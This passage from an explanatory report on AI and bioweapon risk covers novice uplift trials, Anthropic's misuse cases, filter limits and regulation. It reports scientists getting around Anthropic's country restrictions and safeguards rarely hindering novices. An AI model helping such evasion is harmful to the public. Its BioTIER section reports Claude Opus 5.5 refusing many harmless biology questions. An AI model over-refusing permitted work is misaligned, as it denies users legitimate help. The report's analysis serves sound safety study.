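| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the core task where chatbots seemed to help most | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed that same task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Before the results came out, biologists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet and 27% with chatbots. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped to run the trial and wrote that the result surprised most of the forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat (METR, 2026).

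### What a risk ratio of 0.79 means

A *risk ratio* divides the success rate in one group by the success rate in the other:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.052 ÷ 0.066 = 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that chatbots made no difference, and a ratio of 2 that they doubled the success rate. Taken literally, 0.79 means that people with chatbots were about a fifth less likely to succeed, but only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. If two more chatbot users had completed them, the ratio would have been 1.18, suggesting that chatbots helped.

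The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with chatbots could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

The forecasters had expected 27% of novices to succeed with a chatbot and 12% without one, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. The trial clearly contradicted the 27% forecast, but it could not rule out that chatbots more than double a small chance of success.

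Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weaker than some accounts of the trial make it appear.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the chance that chatbots helped at all at about 85%. This estimate uses more information than the headline result, but the researchers turned to it only after the main measure had produced so few successes, so it suggests an effect without confirming one.

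### Further, but not to the end

Two other results suggested that chatbots helped. Chatbot users finished the task in the table about six days sooner. When the researchers split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

That count is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Someone who gets a long way into a task counts as a success at every earlier step, so a modest early advantage can produce small leads at many steps. The significant gain among people with good attendance also needs some caution, because random assignment balanced the full groups but did not determine who kept attending. Still, the direction of the results is fairly consistent, and it makes sense that a chatbot would be most useful to a beginner who doesn't know where to start.

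Whether partial progress matters depends on what stopped the participants. If they ran out of time, a faster start might help a determined person a good deal, since that person could spend a year on the work instead of eight weeks. Reaching the same point sooner would help little if they were stopped by a problem that chatbots couldn't help with.

The five successes without AI give a measured baseline for what novices can do with the internet alone, which experts had disagreed about widely before the trial. They do not mean that one novice in 15 could make a weapon, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Real attackers would have to find a laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project themselves, without attracting attention.

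### 57 novices at a computer

The other main study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), took place on computers rather than in a laboratory. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, asked novices to answer difficult biology questions and solve problems. The paper describes 57 participants, ten from subjects such as English and philosophy and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. They worked through eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

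Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure compares their odds of being right, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time and those with models just over 17%, so people with models were about three and a half times as likely to be right. On average, they still got most of the questions wrong.

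On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

This is strong evidence of a large effect on written work, because the lower end of the interval is well above 1. The exact size is less certain. Many of the participants who answered written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for doing well. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to think the participants didn't cheat, but it also gave those without AI little reason to persist with a question they found hopeless. A person planning an attack would presumably try harder.

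One of the eight sets showed no benefit from AI. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the most important published paper on the subject for this set. They suspect that models help largely by finding the right source, so the advantage disappears when everyone already has it. Mistakes in how they presented this set make the comparison less reliable, but their explanation is plausible and again shows how much uplift depends on the resources people have without AI.

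Models alone often scored higher than novices using models. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On one general exam, novices with models beat every model alone, but a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the result is weak evidence that novices add anything to what models can do alone.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards barely hindered dangerous use goes further than the evidence, because some of the questions came from general biology tests, which safeguards are not meant to block. Still, the safeguards of mid-2025 seem to have rarely got in the way of novices working on this sort of material.

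### How both results can be true

The laboratory trial was very imprecise, but the difference probably reflects a smaller benefit from chatbots in the laboratory rather than chance. If chatbots had multiplied the odds of finishing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16 too, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%. That is a risk ratio of 3.4, which is outside the trial's interval.

Answering a question is easier than doing the work, partly because the expert who wrote the question has already chosen the facts that matter. A beginner may not know that an experiment has failed, or which of a dozen details to mention. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, similarly argues that existing exams built from the charts and pictures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday laboratory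 work.

Trained scientists notice the gap as well. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory.

Some skills are also hard to put into words, and people learn them by watching and practising. Biologists call this *tacit knowledge*. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. A video can show how something should look, and a chatbot's written description is a poor substitute.

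Novices also failed to get many of the correct answers that the models could give, judging by the models' scores when working alone. In the laboratory, 40% of chatbot users never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. Chatbot users' faith in chatbots declined between the second week and the eighth, while people without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more, or sent more pictures, did better on the one task with enough successes to check. Using a chatbot more may not be enough if the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

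Laboratory work also consists of many steps that all have to succeed. In an invented example, a project has three stages and a novice has a 40% chance of passing each:

0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 6.4%

If a chatbot raises the chance of success at each stage from 40% to 45%, the novice completes the whole project 9.1% of the time, a gain of less than three points. A trial with 77 people per group has almost no chance of detecting a gain that small. An exam counts each correct answer separately, so the same kind of help is much easier to see.

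### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The novices in Active Site's trial may have failed because they lacked hands-on skill or because the models gave them wrong answers. For several months, many people read the result as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects the public. If they were right, the protection might last even as chatbots improve, because a chatbot can't steady a beginner's hands. But newer models make fewer mistakes, so any protection that came from wrong answers would probably shrink.

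In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the trial's records. They examined a task that required some planning at a computer before hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 chatbot users as getting the planning right. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most appeared to have failed during the hands-on work.

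Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had gone on to use a plan that could not have worked. Only 29 chatbot users had a workable plan in their final attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21% (12 out of 56). The researchers also found that the models had often given incorrect advice in the conversations.

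This considerably weakens the claim that poor hands-on skill was the main obstacle, at least for this task. But better advice might not have doubled the number of successes, because the people who ended up with a good plan may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. And 17 of the 29 still failed at the hands-on work.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. They have good evidence that the advice has improved, but nobody has measured whether novices would turn it into finished work.

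Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that inexperience is a weak defence, because misuse may require only basic skills. This is expert opinion, and experts forecast Active Site's results poorly. But one of those results supports their argument, since more than half of the novices with only the internet completed a task that biologists had thought people could learn only from a mentor. Other tasks proved harder than expected, so "tacit knowledge" is probably too broad a term for a barrier that varies so much between tasks.

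### People with some training

Trials that focus on complete beginners may miss the people whom chatbots help most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial found a larger gain for biologists than for students, but neither gain was statistically significant, and the biologists used a less restricted model.

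A trial that Anthropic reported in 2026 gives somewhat firmer evidence. It appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's published account of the model's tests. Biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a hypothetical catastrophe. Those with access to the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

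That test was also done on paper. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists do dangerous work in a laboratory. According to METR, such a trial would be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define without an established procedure, and the research would itself need close supervision. The lack of a trial is a serious gap, because a trained biologist starts much nearer to being dangerous than a novice does, so a small amount of help could matter more. However, there are far fewer trained biologists, and hardly any of them want to hurt anyone.

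### What is known about current models

Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial, and the models it tested were out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. There are several kinds of newer evidence.

AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025. In one of its studies, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scored plans out of ten and treated anything below five as lacking something essential. It also tested some AI-written plans in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect, which makes it more likely that the large gain in written plans is real.

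AISI adds that, in its internal studies, novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they have a model. This does not necessarily contradict Active Site's trial, because AISI does not say how many people succeeded or how a group without AI performed. Five people in Active Site's trial succeeded without AI, so success with a model isn't evidence of uplift. AISI also found that people who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but they may just have been more persistent.

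A small trial from November 2026 did use a current model. Reflection, an AI company, compared a pre-release version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 novices, ten with each model, who wrote plans for a hypothetical weapon. They did no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. The company says laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

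Reflection compared Beam with a rival model instead of with the internet because it wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already use. OpenAI reasoned the same way about the largest GPT-2. In both cases, small increases in danger could add up over several releases.

Exams are the only evidence produced as quickly as new models are released. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, describes OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable in biology. Its scores were mixed compared with those of earlier models, with no sudden jump. This is mildly reassuring about this release, but it gives little indication of how GPT-6.2 Astra compares with the models in Active Site's trial, which were more than a year older.

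Developers therefore have to use their judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that the underlying model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make a known weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it was somewhat uncertain about this. The first conclusion goes further than any published laboratory trial supports. That may still be reasonable, since a company that waited for proof would have released the model before getting it.

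Repeating Active Site's trial with current models would be more informative than another exam. METR's researcher suggests running such a trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, which is less than one of the leading biology exams cost, and most of that was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. The main difficulty is finding people who can run a trial, since the 2025 one took a team of four more than a year.

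The next trial should also be larger, or give people longer to finish. Active Site's trial had groups of 77 and 76 people. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

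## The biology cases Anthropic reported in 2026

The trials measured what volunteers could do with a chatbot on tasks that researchers set, so they couldn't show whether anyone was choosing to use one for dangerous biology. Anthropic published some evidence on that question on 10 September 2026, in the same report that described nine influence operations. The report presented five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. All of these people were working scientists and most had links to a government, but nobody has shown that any of them wanted a weapon.

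### Five research projects

Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, because identifying the researchers could expose them to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company was also unsure what the researchers were trying to do.

| Who was doing the research, according to Anthropic | What they used Claude for | What Anthropic's filter did |
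|---|---|---|
| Virologists planning work at a military research institute | Drafting a grant application, and later editing accounts of the research | Blocked the requests about the application |
| A researcher at a credible institution outside the US | Planning studies, analysing data, deciding which experiments mattered most, and editing | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models |
| A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Drafting a complete grant application | Allowed it |
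| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Building a database and design software, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Allowed most of it |
| A researcher in a national public research programme | Computer-based design work and quarterly progress reports | Allowed most of it |

The amount of help varied. The second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical, because the models involved could not do biology at an expert's level. In the third case, a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, wrote an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and contingency plans. This work is a large part of what a senior scientist contributes to a project.

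None of this measures uplift, because there is no baseline. A laboratory that can apply for such a grant employs people who can write the proposal, and they might have produced a similar one in a few weeks without Claude. Someone would still have to fund the proposal and do the experiments. Saving a few weeks of writing helps any research group, but much less than making an experiment succeed that would otherwise have failed.

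Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these cases. In the first case, the people who had given the virologists access to Claude were using it again within days, and the research continued to advance.

### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Until then, such evidence had come from academics, governments, international organisations and journalists. These groups usually have to reconstruct a research programme from outside, but an AI company may see the plan while the scientist is still drafting it.

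Anthropic says that research groups linked to "state actors of concern" are doing significant dual-use work, that they want American AI models badly enough to evade its controls, and that they often know how others could misuse the work. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat to which Claude is contributing.

The company also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for misuse, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. The five cases are the most worrying ones the company found when it searched for worrying examples, so they are almost no evidence of how common such work is among the biologists who use Claude.

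Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presents the purpose of the research as settled, which Anthropic never did. The *New York Times* headline more carefully says "possible efforts", but "blocked" is only partly right, because in three of the five cases the filter let through most or all of the work and Anthropic acted against the accounts afterwards.

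Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of these cases, because the conversations are private and the institutions are anonymous. Anthropic also sells the product and decides which cases to publish. But if it had wanted only to look vigilant, it probably would not have reported that its filter allowed so much.

### Why a filter can't read intent

Anthropic's filter is a *classifier*, a program that examines conversations and blocks those that appear to involve dangerous biology. It can recognise a subject quite well, but someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon can ask the same question. For example, a study of why one strain of a virus spreads more easily than another can help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, or help someone create one.

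Suppose that 1,000 scientists send Claude the same question and one of them wants a weapon. The filter must either allow all 1,000 questions or block them all. A better filter wouldn't solve this, because nothing in the text distinguishes that scientist from the other 999. Narayanan and Kapoor described the same problem with phishing emails.

People with bad intentions also have every reason to leave them out of their requests. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone "in a comic book kind of way", as Engadget reports. Anthropic argues that openly stating a wish to do harm suggests an unsophisticated user. Its safeguards would probably stop that person, and the company would tell the authorities. A skilled user can make each request look beneficial, so the warning signs appear only when someone reads the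 whole project together with what is known about the institution.

Even the scientist may not know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after being promoted into an inner circle. A scientist outside that circle who used a chatbot could have given it honest but wrong answers about the purpose of their work.

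Clues outside the request are often ambiguous too. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the progress reports vague about which substances the project was studying. That could be a sign of a hidden military purpose or ordinary caution from a scientist with unpublished results and competitors.

### Vetted access and its costs

Anthropic originally designed the filter only to stop novices from getting the information they would need to make known biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The last two cases involved new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons, so the filter mostly did not block that work, as intended. Extending it to cover all such work would also block a great deal of drug research.

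Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access programmes. Filters would still block the most dangerous material for everyone else. Scientists who needed more would have to prove their identity and workplace, and the company would keep records of their conversations to check for misuse later. The company can't tell from the text of a request what someone intends, but it could use this evidence to judge, at least partly, whether they belong to a legitimate institution and whether their work over several months fits the purpose they gave.

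This would burden honest researchers, who would have to wait for approval and prove their affiliation. Proving affiliation is simple at a large university but harder for an independent scientist, a start-up with three employees or a laboratory in a country the AI company knows little about. Researchers would also have to let the company store their unpublished ideas. A drug developer might reasonably refuse, since its competitors may be customers of the same company.

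A filter broad enough to stop all five cases would probably also interrupt some useful research. Anthropic says elsewhere that Benchling, which makes software for biologists, uses Claude to help researchers organise data and reach findings sooner. It says the research tool Biomni uses Claude to analyse biological data faster and to automate the design of experiments.

Vetting would also have missed most scientists at Biopreparat, Anthropic's own historical example, if it had checked only their personal intentions, because they had no bad ones. Checking the institution would work better, but only if the company could find out what the institution was really doing, and intelligence agencies have sometimes failed at that. Vetting is therefore likely to keep out impostors and people with no scientific reason for asking, but much less likely to uncover a secret government programme. That still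 seems worth the inconvenience for a small set of the most dangerous abilities, though the case weakens as the list of restricted subjects grows.

### What biosecurity experts replied

For *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Céline Gounder, a doctor who writes a health newsletter, asked several experts about the cases. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, says nobody can tell from them whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already make people ill in various parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them. The involvement of a military institute isn't proof of a weapons programme either, since the American military also pays for research on diseases that might infect its troops.

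Koblentz would want to know what else the researchers had published, who funded them, what their institution was affiliated with, and whether there was other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. An AI company has little of this information and may know far less than a government about the country where a scientist works, though it may know far more about what that scientist did in a particular week.

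The most suspicious feature of the cases is that researchers went to some trouble to use Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Koblentz accepts that such secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but says scientists also want the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, also thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the help their American and European colleagues already had. This explanation is quite plausible, because if scientists in a country can't buy a product legally, everyone there who uses it is breaking the rules, whatever they are working on. Evasion is therefore poor evidence of a weapon, though it shows that Anthropic's restrictions by country are fairly easy to get around.

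Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the activity and publishing it, but added, "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary." No US policy requires developers to assess their leading models, or specialised biological ones, for dangers of this kind. Harvard's Belfer Center similarly describes the safeguards on leading models as mostly voluntary.

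Inglesby's objection holds even if Koblentz is right that the scientists in all five cases were harmless. The public learned about them only because one company chose to look and to publish what it found. No rule requires a competitor with the same kind of customers to do either.

### State laboratories and lone novices

Most forecasts and trials about AI and biological weapons concern a person with little training who wants to kill many people. The people in Anthropic's report, by contrast, had scientific training, colleagues and laboratories, and several had government money. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so the absence of a lone novice doesn't show that none has tried.

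A novice needs a chatbot to supply the knowledge and judgement they lack, and the largest laboratory trial found no clear sign that the models of mid-2025 could do that well enough. An expert needs less help and can recognise a bad answer. AI is likely to help an established laboratory mainly by speeding up its work, letting it consider more ideas and spend less time on paperwork and analysis. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can't say the same of its current ones.

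It also affects which defences are useful. The controls on buying materials that Narayanan and Kapoor favour could stop a novice who has no legitimate reason to place an order. The Belfer Center warns that the controls have gaps even against novices, because not all private companies are required to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The controls would do very little against a state laboratory, which can often order supplies legitimately or make its own. A chatbot's refusals wouldn't stop such a laboratory either, though they might slow it down.

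Governments have some influence over other governments. They can inspect a state, sanction it or threaten it with retaliation, and a state usually has to worry about infecting its own population, whereas a terrorist may not care. But a government can use that influence only if it knows that a programme exists, and helping to reveal programmes may be the most valuable thing about Anthropic's cases. The company argues that AI providers will increasingly notice things that governments can't, and that researchers sometimes reveal secrets to a chatbot by accident. Banning the accounts could make this harder, because a banned scientist may move to another company's model, or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

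### MI5's warning

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a similar warning a month after Anthropic's report. He was delivering the agency's annual threat update at its London headquarters on 13 October 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, 2026). CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports that he said AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons and increase cyberattacks and other threats to the UK.

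MI5 deals with terrorists and hostile states and sees secret intelligence about them, so its concern deserves some weight. But "could" gives no indication of how likely the change is or how soon it might come. The phrase also doesn't distinguish between a novice who becomes capable of an attack and a state that prepares one faster.

The published British measurements are less dramatic. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found stronger performance on biology questions, but the models it tested still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. The novices in the laboratory trial also had trouble finishing, though a state laboratory could have its own scientists complete the remaining work.

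## Government and company rules on dangerous capabilities

Companies and governments have had to write rules on dangerous capabilities without a large laboratory trial of current models. Companies acted first, writing rules for themselves. Governments have since added disclosure laws and controls on materials, and in June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two models.

### How an if-then rule works

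Under an *if-then rule*, if a model may be able to do a specified task, its developer must apply a specified safeguard before releasing it. The ability that triggers the rule is a *capability threshold*, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The safeguard might be a filter on conversations, or better security to stop thieves copying the model's weights.

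A rule that requires safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold lets a company commit to an expensive safeguard before a launch date makes the expense harder to accept. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can also support the same rule, since it costs little until a model approaches the threshold.

The word "may" matters because if a safeguard were required only after someone had proved that a model was dangerous, the developer could sell the model while the trials were still running. Stricter rules therefore require the safeguard unless the developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

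Anthropic applied this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. The protections included filters that check conversations as they happen and limits on how quickly data can leave the computers that store the model's weights.

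OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the product "High" for biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI defines "High" by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-2 release, when the company compared the largest model with one it had already published.

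Both decisions were sensible on the evidence of the time, because hindering some biologists with an unnecessary filter is less harmful than leaving out one that could help prevent mass deaths. A later laboratory trial found no significant benefit from chatbots, but it couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, so it doesn't show that the companies were wrong.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, summarised where the companies' biology ratings stood in the middle of 2026:

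| Company | Model | The company's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, but below the threshold for helping experts make new ones |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | "High", as before |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Below the CBRN threshold, but at the level that triggers an alert |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the CBRN threshold |

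Google added precautionary safeguards to both of its models anyway. Each company sets its own threshold and rates its own models, so a model below Google's threshold isn't necessarily less capable than one above OpenAI's. A company can also change its threshold. The ratings are most useful for checking whether a company has kept its promises.

### The cost of refusing harmless questions

Precaution can justify almost any restriction if nobody counts what the restriction costs. Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, built a test that counts both kinds of mistake. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions, which fall into three groups:

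- **Catastrophic risk (249 questions):** a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse to discuss with general users.
- **Dual-use research (149 questions):** work with notable potential for misuse, which a model should discuss only with verified scientists.
- **Related biology (144 questions):** harmless subjects, along with general or widely known facts about risky ones. A model should answer all of these.

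SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the 144 harmless questions and refused about 90. A week later it answered 56.7% and refused about 62. Its refusal rate on the other two groups of questions stayed near 99%.

Anthropic had thus removed nearly a third of the mistaken refusals without any visible loss of protection. The percentages exaggerate the problem for most users because many of the harmless questions are deliberately close to the boundary. A student asking about photosynthesis would rarely run into the filter.

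Grok 4.7, by contrast, answered nearly all the harmless questions, but its refusal rate on the risky ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month. That rate combines the two riskier groups, so it doesn't show how many of the extra answers were about the worst topics.

In both cases the company had changed the filters around a model that was already on sale. A rule that requires safeguard checks only on launch day would miss such changes.

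### The 2023 order and the screening of DNA

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. It did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The 2023 order also addressed synthetic DNA. Companies that make it can *screen* requests by checking whether the sequence resembles a dangerous organism's and whether the customer is legitimate. Under the order, officials wrote a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July kept the basic requirement for federally funded buyers.

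CSET's *AI and Biorisk* explains that materials matter because a design produced with AI is only a digital prediction, and can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. Screening orders for materials therefore works whichever model the customer used, even one with no safeguards. It also involves a fairly small number of suppliers rather than hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

These are good arguments for screening, but the American rule covers the wrong people. Federal research grant recipients have already shown a good deal about who they are, and the rule doesn't cover private buyers with no institution. Congress could extend it to every supplier and every order. Even then, screening would hardly hinder a state laboratory, so safeguards at several stages make sense, as CSET recommends.

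### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). According to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, the order responded mainly to cybersecurity risks.

The order explicitly did not create a licensing system. According to an analysis on Just Security, an online law and policy journal, it could not lawfully have done so without an existing or new statute authorizing it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the framework was a good start but should have been mandatory.

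The government soon showed that it could block a model without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A company that can't reliably identify its foreign customers may have to switch a model off for everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

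Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this arbitrary licensing, imposed after the event. It suggested that officials were less frightened of the model than angry with Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration over military uses of Claude. But the government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry. A grudge against Anthropic may still have played a part, but the request to OpenAI makes it unlikely to be the full explanation.

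OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It objected to making such vetting "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk analysis firm RANE. RANE warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A writer in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had expected the voluntary programme to become compulsory in practice, and took both episodes as confirmation.

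The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether companies can still share models with other governments. Whether they can share them affects the UK AI Security Institute, whose published biology tests depend on access to the leading models. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

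A common objection to rules of this kind is *regulatory capture*, in which the largest companies shape a rule to suit themselves and burden their competitors. The events of June look more like the reverse, since two of the largest companies lost sales. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on speech. Secrecy makes both dangers worse, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has obtained special treatment or an official has forced it to make concessions.

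A detailed test for weapons knowledge could itself be dangerous, so the government has good reason to keep the questions secret, but it could still publish its thresholds. Anthropic, which thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, would then know which ability had caused the problem and what safeguard would solve it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the actual system as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

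### California and the European Union

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are both public, so a company can read them before it builds a model.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | State law since January 2026 | Voluntary, but signing it is a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act |
| Who it is for | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
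| Risks it names | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI without meaningful human oversight; models that escape their developer's control | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state | Assess each risk, decide in advance what level is acceptable, and hold back a model that exceeds it |
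| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company choose what to promise. A developer with undemanding thresholds could comply fully as long as it described them honestly. The law still gives outsiders something to check, which no federal rule does. The European code requires more, because a company has to justify its thresholds to a regulator.

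The revenue threshold in SB 53 partly addresses the complaint about regulatory capture, because start-ups are exempt from most of the paperwork. But it also gives a small company with a dangerous model fewer duties than a large company with a safer one. This matters less while few small companies can afford to train a leading model.

The two sets of rules differ most on persuasion. SB 53 covers only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident, so it probably would not cover a model that swung an election. The EU code covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

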